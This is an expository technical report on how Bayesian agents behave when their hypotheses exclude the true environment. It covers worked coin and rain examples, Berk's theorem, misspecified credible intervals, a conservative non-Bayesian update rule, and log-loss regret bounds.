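# Bayesian agents whose hypotheses exclude the true environment

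## What it means for a Bayesian agent to exclude the truth

A Bayesian agent is an idealized learner that starts with a set of ways the world might be and a probability for each. It revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action that does best on average under its current probabilities. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists all use this model, and many of their best-known theorems about it assume that the truth is in the starting set. Often it isn't, because the seller's model has a straight demand curve where the real one bends, for example, or because the world is too big for the agent to write down. This report is about what happens when the agent keeps updating and acting anyway.

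### The agent and its hypotheses

Each of the agent's hypotheses is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history of actions and observations. The agent's prior is the probability it initially assigns to each environment, and its hypothesis class is the set of environments with nonzero prior probability.

A coin is enough to show the machinery. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and that it does so with probability 0.3, and gives each a prior weight of one half. Its forecast for the first flip is the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A forecaster that averages its hypotheses like this is a mixture predictor. Now the coin lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to heads and divides by the mixture's own 0.45, so the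 weight on 0.6 rises to 2/3 and the weight on 0.3 falls to 1/3. These new weights are the posterior, and the next forecast is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. In general, if w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν and x is the data so far,

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x) is the mixture's probability for the same data.

The rule only ever multiplies, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the agent sees.

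The forecaster becomes an agent when it chooses actions and some of what it observes is a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history, and its value in an environment is its expected total reward there, usually with later rewards counting for less. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in the mixture. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an agent of this kind whose hypothesis class includes every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

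A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. If it is not, the problem is non-realizable and the agent is misspecified. Game theorists use a stricter condition than realizability, saying that a prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment itself positive probability. A continuous prior over every bias a coin could have fails this condition because it gives no single bias positive probability. It can still have the true bias in its support, which means that it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that bias, however small. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) recounts David Freedman's earlier result that, for independent trials with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's beliefs converge to the true chances if and only if the truth is in the prior's support.

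### Measuring how wrong a hypothesis is

Suppose that the coin above is fair. Both hypotheses are false, though 0.6 is plainly less false than 0.3. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the truth gives to an outcome and the probability that the hypothesis gives to it. For a coin with true chance q and hypothesized chance p,

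KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. With p = 0.3 it is about 0.087. The best-fitting set contains the hypotheses in the class with the smallest divergence from the truth, so its only member here is 0.6. KL divergence is zero only for a perfect fit, but it isn't an ordinary distance, because it depends on which of the two chances is the true one. For example, it is 0.51 when the true chance of heads is 0.5 and the hypothesis is 0.9, but 0.37 when the two are swapped.

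These small numbers add up flip by flip. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 over 0.3 are (0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ to (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, about 794 to one. The agent is more than 99.8 per cent sure that a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Berk's theorem describes this drift towards the least bad hypothesis.

Log-loss and regret are two more quantities from the study of forecasting. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. On the fair coin, the hypothesis 0.6 has an average log-loss of 0.714 per flip, while a forecaster who knew the truth would average 0.693. The difference is again the KL divergence. Regret is how much worse the agent did in total than a stated comparator, such as the best hypothesis in its class or the best action available to it.

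### What the agent gets when the truth is in the class

Bayesian agents have strong guarantees in the realizable case, where their hypotheses include the true environment. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) collects these guarantees for a countable class in which every environment has positive prior weight. They rest on the fact that if the true environment μ has weight w(μ), the mixture gives any sequence of observations at least w(μ) times its true probability, since μ is one of the terms in the sum. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, this implies that the agent's forecasts, including those about the infinite future, merge with the truth with probability one. In the long run, the agent therefore learns the value of the policy it follows.

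Merging does not guarantee that the agent acts well, because it covers only what happens under the policy the agent follows. If another policy would yield more reward but the agent believes it would yield less, the agent never tries it and never discovers the mistake. A Bayesian agent can therefore follow a poor policy forever even when its class contains the truth, so some of the problems of misspecified agents also affect correctly specified ones.

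### Why Doob's theorem is no comfort

The best-known argument that Bayesians converge to the truth also needs such an assumption about the world, though less obviously. Joseph Doob published it in 1949, but only outlined the proof, according to Miller's *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018). If the true parameter is drawn at random from the agent's prior, the data are independent draws from the corresponding distribution, and different parameters give different distributions, then with probability one the posterior concentrates around the true parameter. The conditions on the model are very weak.

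The proof relies on the fact that the agent cannot expect its own opinion to move in any particular direction. Before the first flip, the hypothesis 0.6 has weight 0.5. Heads would raise that weight to 2/3, and tails would lower it to 4/11. The agent gives heads a probability of 0.45, so the expected weight after the flip is 0.45 × 2/3 + 0.55 × 4/11 = 0.5. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, and Doob had shown that a bounded martingale converges to a limit, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. The rest of the proof shows that the limit is the right one.

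But the 0.45 and the 0.55 are the agent's own probabilities. If the coin is fair, the expected weight after one flip is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 4/11, about 0.515, so the weight is no longer a martingale. The "probability one" in the theorem is also the agent's own. The agent is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be either 0.6 or 0.3, and gives a frequency of one half probability zero. The fair coin produces a frequency of one half with probability one. Doob's theorem therefore guarantees this agent something only about sequences that a fair coin has probability zero of producing. The theorem describes only the agent's confidence unless every event to which the mixture gives probability zero also has true probability zero, as it does in the realizable case with a grain of truth.

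Critics have long made a milder version of the complaint. A prior that puts all its mass on one point satisfies the theorem trivially, but the agent then converges to the truth only if that point happens to be the truth. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses this case to show that an exception of "measure zero under the agent's prior" can matter more than it sounds. Miller replies that this is a problem only for bad priors, since a prior with positive density over a finite-dimensional parameter space leaves exceptions of zero volume. This is a fair reply within its limits, but Miller grants that one can't tell whether any given point is an exception, and that the exceptions can be very numerous in infinite-dimensional models. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, adds that the truth usually has prior probability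 zero too, and that the two null sets might coincide. Miller's defence doesn't help a misspecified agent, because the theorem is proved under a different law from the one that generates the data. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, accordingly treat this mismatch as the more important of the theorem's limits.

Belot considers an agent that watches a string of bits and tries to work out whether it encodes a rational number. Agents that are open-minded in a certain natural sense fail on typical strings, yet every one of them assigns probability zero to failing. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. Elga replies in *Bayesian Humility* that the argument has no force against Bayesians who give up countable additivity, the rule for summing the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events. *Bayesian Convergence to the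 Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* argues that the worry mostly goes away if one considers large but finite numbers of observations. Both replies concern how much confidence rationality demands, and neither gives the agent with the fair coin any reason to trust its 0.6.

### Two reasons for leaving the truth out

A hypothesis class can seem broad and still exclude the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on one response to the problem, describes an agent that considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely but assumes that the flips are independent. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the agent's forecast for heads approaches one half, which matches the frequency of heads but misses the pattern. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast oscillates forever,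 and at the end of each run the agent assigns a probability of roughly two thirds to the side that won't come up at all in the next run.

One way an agent can come to have a hypothesis class that excludes the truth is through bias or deliberate simplification. Esponda and Pouzo's examples include people who overrate themselves, overlook correlations or leave out a relevant variable, and people who knowingly adopt a reduced model because the real environment is too complicated. In these cases, a better-informed designer could solve the problem by writing down the missing hypothesis and adding it to the class.

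The other reason is that some environments cannot fit in the agent's hypothesis class. For any forecaster, one can define a sequence whose next bit is always the one the forecaster considers less likely. The forecaster then does no better than chance, while anyone who knows the rule makes no mistakes. Computing that sequence requires running the forecaster. Similarly, an agent that is part of its world faces an environment that takes at least as much computation as the agent itself. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that a forecaster always takes more computation than any hypothesis in its class. Adding hypotheses doesn't help much, because it increases the computation required for both the agent and the world that contains it.

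### Data that arrive anyway and data that the agent produces

The agent's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands. With passive data like these, each hypothesis has a fixed divergence from the truth, so the set of best-fitting hypotheses is also fixed, even if the agent's beliefs keep shifting among them.

Now suppose the agent chooses which of two coins to flip. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.6 and coin B with probability 0.3, but the agent is sure that both have the same bias and considers every value of that bias possible. If it always flips A, the best-fitting bias is 0.6. If it always flips B, it is 0.3. If it flips each half the time, the best fit is 0.45, which is true of neither coin. So which hypothesis fits best depends on how the agent behaves. Its behaviour depends in turn on its beliefs, since an agent that wants reward will choose its flips according to what it currently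 thinks of the coins. Esponda and Pouzo handle this by making the KL divergence a function of the action as well as the hypothesis and averaging it over the actions the agent takes. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs put weight only on the hypotheses that best fit the data its actions produce. The agent is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

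### How three fields came to the problem

Statisticians were the first to study this problem. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz replaced Doob's argument with one that holds under the true distribution, provided that the prior gives weight to every KL neighbourhood of it. A year later Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped the assumption that the model contains the truth. Halbert White did the same for maximum-likelihood estimation in 1982, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to infinite-dimensional models. Economists reached the problem separately in the 1970s, through their work on equilibrium. Frank Hahn held in 1973 that an economy is in equilibrium when new data no longer make anyone revise their theory, even if the theory is wrong, and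 Alan Kirman modelled firms with erroneous theories in 1975. According to Esponda and Pouzo, this early work had no systematic connection to Berk's until they provided one in 2016. Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, reached the problem through computer science's idealized agents. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked how an agent could learn about a universe that contains and computes it, and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) listed what could go wrong without realizability, including posteriors that oscillate forever and badly calibrated probabilities. By then Kosoy had proposed hypotheses that describe only some features of the environment and leave the rest open. More recently, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,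 studied a variant of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions but is outside its own hypothesis class, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) takes up a computable form of Kosoy's models, in which a hypothesis fixes only a range for the probability of the next bit.

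## A coin whose bias is not among the hypotheses

An agent watches repeated flips of a fair coin but considers only four possible biases, 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. It starts with a weight of one quarter on each and correctly treats the flips as independent. Its only mistake is leaving out the true bias, 0.5. Esponda and Pouzo use this example, which is simple enough to work through by hand, to illustrate Berk's theorem.

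For a fair coin, the KL divergence of a hypothesized bias p simplifies to −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The table includes the two biases compared earlier, along with 0.25 and 0.9. Its last column is again calculated for 50 heads in the first 100 flips.

| Bias | KL divergence from the fair coin | Odds in favour of 0.6 over this bias after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 229,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 794 to 1 |
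| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

The next-best hypothesis after 0.6 is 0.3. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 over 0.3 by 2, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. The natural log of the odds therefore changes by +0.693 or −0.560, which averages 0.067 per flip, the difference between the two divergences. At this rate the odds double about every ten flips and reach roughly 10²⁹ to one after a thousand.

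An actual run of flips will deviate from this. After 100 flips, 0.3 is still ahead of 0.6 if 44 or fewer came up heads, which has a probability of about 14 per cent. After 1,000 flips, it is still ahead if 446 or fewer came up heads, which has a probability below 0.04 per cent. The probability falls because the drift grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the random fluctuation grows only with the square root of that number.

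On either side of the true bias, closer hypotheses fit better, so the best fit is either the closest listed value below the true bias or the closest one above it. Of these two, the one with the smaller KL divergence fits better. For example, if the true bias is 0.448, a hypothesis of 0.6 fits slightly better than one of 0.3, even though 0.3 is numerically closer.

### Berk's theorem

Berk proved in 1966 that the same thing happens much more generally. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the best-fitting set, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Esponda and Pouzo give a version that also covers the speed. It applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution, under these conditions:

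- The hypotheses correspond to a closed and bounded set of parameter values.
- The probability of each outcome varies continuously with the parameter.
- The ratio between the true and the hypothesized probability of an outcome, in either direction, stays below a bound that may depend on the outcome but has a finite average.
- The prior density stays above some positive number everywhere on the set.

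Now take any closed set C of hypotheses that contains none of the best-fitting ones. Let ρ be the difference between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest in the whole class. Then there is a constant L such that, after t observations,

posterior weight of C ≤ L · e^(−t(ρ − δₜ)),

where δₜ is an error that goes to zero with probability one under the true distribution.

The four-bias agent meets all these conditions. Its list is finite, and no outcome is more than five times as likely under the truth as under any of its hypotheses. An agent that allowed only "always heads" and "always tails" would not meet them. The first head would eliminate "always tails", the first tail would eliminate "always heads", and Bayes' rule would then require dividing zero by zero.

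The proof writes the posterior weight of C as a fraction. The numerator sums prior weight times likelihood over the hypotheses in C, and the denominator sums it over the whole class. Dividing every likelihood by the true probability of the data leaves the fraction unchanged. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio between a hypothesis θ and the truth converges to −KL(θ), so after t observations the likelihood ratio is roughly e^(−t·KL(θ)). Continuity and the bound on the ratios make this approximation hold for all hypotheses at once.

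Let m be the smallest divergence in the class. Because of the gap in divergence, every hypothesis in C has a divergence of at least m + ρ, so the numerator is at most about e^(−t(m + ρ)).

We still need to show that the denominator isn't just as small. For any small ε, the prior gives some positive weight W to the hypotheses with a divergence below m + ε, and these alone make the denominator at least about W · e^(−t(m + ε)). The fraction is therefore at most about e^(−t(ρ − ε))/W, which goes to zero as t grows if ε < ρ.

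The prior matters only through W, which does not change with t, so the prior can delay the result but not alter it. If the agent started with odds of a million to one for 0.3 over 0.6, the odds would become even after about 207 flips at the average pace.

Shalizi describes Berk's restrictions on likelihoods and parameter spaces as rather strong, but Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates under Possibly Incorrect Models*, call Berk's conditions somewhat weaker than their own, though less explicit. Bunke and Milhaud allow unbounded parameter sets and also prove that when there is a single best fit, the posterior mean and similar estimates converge to it.

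### Two hypotheses that fit equally well

Suppose now that the agent allows only 0.25 and 0.75. Both have a divergence of 0.144 from the fair coin, and Berk's theorem does not determine how the agent will divide its belief between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds equal the prior odds times 3 to the power of heads minus tails. The logarithm of the odds is a random walk without drift, which moves up or down by ln 3 with equal probability.

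This agent repeatedly becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis and later of the other, even though the evidence favours neither on average. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails follows a random walk, which keeps returning to its starting point but strays further and further from it. After 10,000 flips, the two numbers typically differ by about 80, which gives odds of around 10³⁸ to one. The probability that the agent is then more than 99 per cent sure of one of its hypotheses is about 96 per cent. With probability one, its weight on 0.25 comes arbitrarily close to one and arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

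No prior prevents this, as long as it gives both hypotheses some weight, because the prior only sets the starting point of the walk. An agent that starts with odds of a million to one in favour of 0.25 changes its mind once heads lead by 13. A driftless walk of this kind reaches every level with probability one, and in half of all cases heads build up this lead within about 370 flips. (The average wait is infinite, because a few runs take extremely long.)

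A near-tie looks much like an exact tie for a long time. If the coin's true bias is 0.501, the agent eventually settles on 0.75, but it takes around 250,000 flips for the cumulative drift towards 0.75 to match the typical size of the random fluctuations.

Bunke and Milhaud analyze a tie for best fit in a continuous class of hypotheses. The hypotheses are normal distributions whose variance depends on the mean, for example with mean θ and variance 1 + θ². If the true distribution has mean 0 and variance 3, the best fits are θ = 1 and θ = −1. Setting θ = 0 matches the true mean but fits worse, because it makes the variance only 1. At any given large sample size, the posterior is concentrated near 1 with probability about one half and near −1 otherwise. The posterior mean never settles, and it comes arbitrarily close to every value between −1 and 1 infinitely often. It usually agrees in large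 samples with the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability, but here the maximum-likelihood estimate jumps back and forth while staying near 1 or −1.

### What the agent's confidence is worth

The agent with four hypotheses ends up almost certain that the coin's bias is 0.6. Its confidence depends on how much better 0.6 fits than the other three, since only the differences between divergences affect the posterior. It would be just as confident if all four hypotheses fitted much worse by the same amount.

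The agent might at least know how precisely it has located the best-fitting value. Bayesians usually express this precision with a credible interval, a range to which the posterior gives, say, 95 per cent probability. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies this practice when the model is correct, smooth and has finitely many parameters. In large samples, the posterior is then approximately normal, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and a 95 per cent credible interval contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples.

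Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that only part of this holds when the model is wrong. The posterior is still approximately normal and centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate, which converges to the best-fitting value, but its width can be wrong. With a single parameter and n observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. The variance of the estimate across samples is about S/(nV²), where S is the variance of the derivative of the log-likelihood at that minimum. A correct model guarantees that S = V, so the two variances are equal.

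In one example, the agent's model treats the data as normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, while the true variance is σ². The best-fitting mean is still the true mean, so the wrong variance does not distort the agent's central estimate. After n observations, its 95 per cent credible interval extends 1.96/√n to either side, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If the true standard deviation is 2, the interval contains the true mean only 67 per cent of the time, and if it is 10, only 16 per cent. If it is one half, the interval is wider than necessary and almost always contains the true mean. More data do not correct these rates, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

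Suppose an agent considers every possible bias of a coin, but the clerk recording its data writes down each flip twice. The agent takes 100 flips for 200. Its estimate still converges to the true bias, but its 95 per cent intervals contain that bias only about 83 per cent of the time. A statistician who suspected the problem could estimate S and V separately and widen the interval, but Bayes' rule has no step for doing so.

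### Larger classes and dependent data

The proof of Berk's theorem needs the law of large numbers to hold for all hypotheses at once, and in a very rich class it may not. Shalizi's example, applied to a coin, adds one hypothesis for each finite sequence of heads and tails, under which that sequence repeats forever. After 100 flips, one of these hypotheses has predicted every flip correctly, while the true distribution gave the same data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That hypothesis will almost certainly fail within a few more flips, but by then another has a perfect record. Unless such hypotheses have very little prior weight, the posterior can keep favouring ones that are about to fail.

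Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 extension to infinite-dimensional classes still assumes independent data, but it adds a condition that rules out this kind of flexibility. Their theorem uses a distance εₙ from the best fit that shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The prior must give a weight of at least e^(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, to the hypotheses that fit almost as well as the best one. The added condition limits entropy, a measure of how rich the class is. It must be possible to cover the hypotheses further away with at most e^(nεₙ²) convex sets, each of which can be reliably distinguished from the best fit by a test on the data. (A set of distributions is convex if it contains all mixtures of its members.) The posterior then concentrates within a constant multiple of εₙ of the best fit.

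Giving prior weight to hypotheses near the best fit does not guarantee that the posterior will concentrate there. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives two examples. In the first, the prior gives positive weight to every set of hypotheses that fit nearly as well as the best one, but none to the distributions that resemble it. This is possible because, when the model is wrong, two very different hypotheses can have the same divergence from the truth, as coin biases of 0.25 and 0.75 do when the true bias is 0.5. It couldn't happen in a correctly specified problem, where a hypothesis with a divergence near zero must resemble the truth. In the second example, the prior also gives weight to the distributions that resemble the best fit, and the posterior still fails to concentrate there.

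Misspecification is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart apply their theorem to regression, where the aim is to estimate how one variable depends on others. A Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve.

Shalizi drops the assumption of independent data and, in place of the ordinary law of large numbers, assumes that each hypothesis's log-likelihood ratio to the truth, divided by the number of time steps, converges to a constant. This excludes the coin from the previous section whose runs keep doubling in length. The prior must also give exponentially little weight to hypotheses for which convergence is slow. The speed of convergence depends on the process that generates the data, and Shalizi notes that conditions on the prior alone don't seem to be enough. This is awkward for an agent that must choose its prior before it knows anything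 about that process.

Shalizi's main example is a machine that repeatedly flips a fair coin and writes either "0" or "11". Predicting the next digit can require knowing whether the current run of 1s has odd or even length. The agent's hypotheses all have finite memory, meaning that the next digit depends only on some fixed number of previous ones. All of them are false, because a run can be longer than any fixed memory. But hypotheses with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, so no hypothesis fits best. With a suitable prior, the posterior shifts to longer and longer memories, and the probability of any fixed length goes to zero. The agent's forecasts for the next digit still converge to the true probabilities.

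### A non-Bayesian rule that can do better

The agent that allows only 0.25 and 0.75 could make perfect forecasts by keeping half its weight on each. Bayes' rule won't let it. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a more conservative rule that will. At each step the agent works out the Bayesian update but moves only a fraction γ of the way towards it:

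new belief = (1 − γ) · old belief + γ · Bayesian update.

The fraction shrinks over time, for example as 1/n or 1/√n, but it must not shrink so fast that the agent effectively stops learning. If the data are independent, there are finitely many outcomes and hypotheses, and every hypothesis gives every outcome positive probability, then the agent's forecast provably converges to the mixture of its hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Both the four-bias agent and the two-bias agent would then forecast heads with probability one half in the limit.

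Suppose the two-bias agent has a weight of 0.8 on the bias 0.75. Under Bayes' rule, a head would raise this weight to 0.92 and a tail would lower it to 0.57. With a fair coin, the average of these two new weights is about 0.75, so the weight is pulled back towards the middle. The same pull acts on the Bayesian agent, but its random steps are too large for the pull to keep the weight there. When the steps shrink, the randomness averages out and the pull remains.

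The conservative rule has an advantage only if some mixture is better than every single hypothesis. If the agent allows just 0.6 and 0.9, the best mixture for a fair coin is 0.6 alone, and the conservative rule ends up with the same forecast as Bayes' rule. Bervoets and colleagues also point out that their agent learns the same thing in the limit as a Bayesian who includes every mixture as a hypothesis, so the comparison is partly between a larger class and a smaller one. The conservative rule gives the agent the benefit of the larger class without the work of updating on it. They mention someone who wrongly believes that diet and sleep are independent causes of health. Mixtures of independent distributions can represent the correlation, so the conservative agent ends up with correct forecasts.

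An agent may want to identify the state of the world rather than forecast well. Suppose the state is either A or B, and is in fact A, where a particular signal appears two thirds of the time. If the agent believes that the signal has a probability of 1/10 in A and 9/10 in B, Bayes' rule makes it certain of B. The conservative rule leaves it with a probability of 7/24 on A, which is better. But if the agent has the two probabilities the other way round, Bayes' rule makes it correctly certain of A, while the conservative rule leaves it with a probability of only 17/24 on A. In the limit, the conservative agent's beliefs about the state are closer to the truth than the Bayesian's only when the Bayesian fails to identify the state.

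When the class does contain the truth, the conservative rule still finds it, but can take extremely long. If a coin's true bias is 0.6 and the agent considers 0.6 and 0.3, Bayes' rule typically produces odds of over a hundred million to one in favor of 0.6 after 100 flips. With γ = 1/n, a rough calculation suggests that the conservative rule would still have about a tenth of the weight on 0.3 after a million flips.

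If γ stays constant, the agent's forecast keeps fluctuating around the best mixture, and a smaller γ makes the fluctuations smaller. Bervoets and colleagues also consider a tempered posterior, in which the agent raises the likelihood to a power below one so that data count for less. Tempering does not lead to the best mixture. With a power of one half, the four-bias agent still becomes certain of 0.6, but takes about twice as many flips, because its log odds for 0.6 over 0.3 grow by 0.033 per flip instead of 0.067.

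## A forecaster scored on data that none of its models describe

Berk's theorem describes what a misspecified agent comes to believe. A separate guarantee covers the agent's forecasts. It holds for every possible sequence of data, so it needs no assumption about the true environment.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each morning and considers two hypotheses, each with a prior weight of one half. Under one, it rains each day with probability 0.7, and under the other, with probability 0.3, independently of other days in both cases. In fact, it rains every second day, starting on day one.

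As in the realizable case, the mixture's probability ξ(x) for the data x is at least as large as any single term in its sum. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the guarantee:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w(ν))

The probability a forecaster gives to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each day's weather, so −ln ξ(x) is the mixture's total log-loss. This exceeds the total for any hypothesis ν by at most ln(1/w(ν)). For the rain forecaster, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, where a nat is the unit of log-loss for natural logarithms.

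Over 100 days, each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.7 to what happens on 50 of the days and 0.3 on the other 50. Its total log-loss is 50 × 0.357 + 50 × 1.204, or 78.0 nats, so the mixture's loss can be at most 78.7. The mixture's loss exactly equals that of each hypothesis, because both give the whole sequence the same probability and the mixture averages the two. If it had rained every day, the hypothesis that gives rain a probability of 0.7 would have lost 35.7 nats and the mixture 36.4, which is the maximum difference of 0.7.

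A forecaster that predicted the pattern with certainty would have lost nothing. One that forecast 0.5 every morning would have lost 69.3 nats, almost nine fewer than the mixture. On the first day the mixture forecasts 0.5, and it rains. The rain raises the weight of the 0.7 hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the next forecast 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but that day is dry. The dry day returns the weights to one half each, and the cycle repeats. So the mixture gives rain a probability of 0.58 on every dry day and 0.5 on every wet day, and its forecasts never improve.

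The bound also applies to the agent in the previous section that kept switching between near-certainty in the 0.25 hypothesis and near-certainty in the 0.75 hypothesis. However much its beliefs swing, its total log-loss is never more than 0.69 nats above that of whichever hypothesis has the lower total so far.

A forecaster loses little by adding a hypothesis that might be right. If the rain forecaster had also given a weight of one in a thousand to "wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one", its total log-loss would never exceed ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, however long the pattern continued. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses the same inequality to measure how fast the forecasts converge in the realizable case. Their expected KL divergence from the true environment μ, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w(μ)). If μ is not in the class, the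 bound also includes the total divergence of the best hypothesis from μ, which usually grows every day.

### Classes with continuous parameters

The bound can't be applied directly to a forecaster that considers every daily probability of rain between 0 and 1, because no single value has positive prior weight and ln(1/w) is infinite. But values close to the best-fitting one predict almost as well. Log-loss per day rises with the square of the distance from the best fit, so after n days the total log-loss of any value within about 1/√n of it is higher by at most a constant. The combined prior weight of these values is proportional to 1/√n, which adds about ½ ln n to the mixture's log-loss. If the hypotheses have d parameters, the combined weight is proportional to n^(-d/2), and the extra log-loss is (d/2) ln n plus a constant.

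With a uniform prior over the probability of rain, the mixture's forecast after k wet days out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace used this rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, as Ryabko (2020) recounts in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. When wet and dry days alternate, the rule loses 71.4 nats in 100 days, which is 2.1 more than the best hypothesis, a 0.5 chance of rain each day. After 10,000 days this regret is still only 4.4 nats, so the regret per day has fallen from 0.02 to 0.0004. But the rule still loses about 0.69 nats a day, because no hypothesis in the class represents the alternation.

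The constant depends on the prior. If it rains on all 100 days, the regret of Laplace's rule is 4.6 nats. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice that here gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. Its regret is 2.9 nats if it rains every day and 2.5 nats if wet and dry days alternate.

Averaging over the hypotheses is better than picking one. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) cites a result by Grünwald and de Rooij on forecasters that always use the hypothesis that has fitted best so far. For a family of one-parameter models, the regret of these forecasters is (c/2) ln n plus a constant, where c is the true variance of the data divided by the variance under the best-fitting hypothesis. If the true variance is four times the variance under that hypothesis, the regret grows four times as fast as necessary.

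### Worst-case, well-specified and misspecified regret

Researchers measure the best achievable regret in different ways, depending on what data they allow:

- **Worst-case regret** allows any sequence of data, and the comparator is the hypothesis that turns out to fit that sequence best.
- **Well-specified regret** assumes that one of the hypotheses generated the data, and compares the forecaster with that hypothesis on average.
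- **Misspecified regret** allows independent draws from distributions outside the class, and the comparator is the hypothesis that fits the distribution best.

Misspecified regret is at least well-specified regret and at most worst-case regret. For many smooth models with d parameters, worst-case regret is about d/2 nats higher than well-specified regret, because its comparator is chosen after seeing the data. For example, a fair coin seldom lands heads exactly 50 times in 100, so a bias chosen after the flips fits them better than 0.5 does, by about half a nat on average. Feder and Polyanskiy show that choosing the comparator this way raises well-specified regret to about the worst-case level, even though the forecasts are no worse.

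Normalized maximum likelihood, due to Yuri Shtarkov, minimizes the worst-case regret. It gives each possible sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any hypothesis gives it. With the two original rain hypotheses and a period of two days, the highest probability is 0.49 for two wet days, 0.49 for two dry days and 0.21 for each of the two mixed sequences. These add up to 1.4, so the method divides each by 1.4, and its regret is ln 1.4, or 0.34 nats, whatever the weather. The Bayesian mixture has a regret of 0.52 nats if the two days are alike and zero if they differ.

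### Normal hypotheses and data from any distribution

Feder and Polyanskiy asked whether misspecified regret is closer to well-specified or worst-case regret. Their main theorem is about d-dimensional normal distributions with unit variance in every direction and an unknown mean in a closed and bounded region. The data are independent draws from any distribution. As the number of observations grows, the difference between misspecified and well-specified regret goes to zero, while worst-case regret remains d/2 nats higher. With enough data, allowing for the possibility that the normal model is wrong therefore adds almost nothing to a forecaster's regret.

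When the true distribution is far from every hypothesis, the comparator's forecasts are also bad, so the distributions that produce the most regret are close to the class. Feder and Polyanskiy also prove more generally that, if the set of possible truths is not too rich, misspecified regret lies between the well-specified regret of the class and that of a slightly larger class. The larger class adds distributions with a small KL divergence from some hypothesis.

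The standard forecasters don't quite achieve the optimum for the normal class. Suppose that d = 1 and the mean lies between −b and b. The usual Bayesian estimator is a mixture with a uniform prior over this interval, which is the Jeffreys prior here. If the true variance is V, both this mixture and normalized maximum likelihood typically have a regret of about the worst-case figure minus V/2. That is optimal when V = 1, but half a nat too high when the data hardly vary. Feder and Polyanskiy correct this by forecasting with a variance of about 1 − 1/n. Over n observations, the narrower distribution lowers the regret by half a nat and raises it by V/2, so the regret no longer depends on V.

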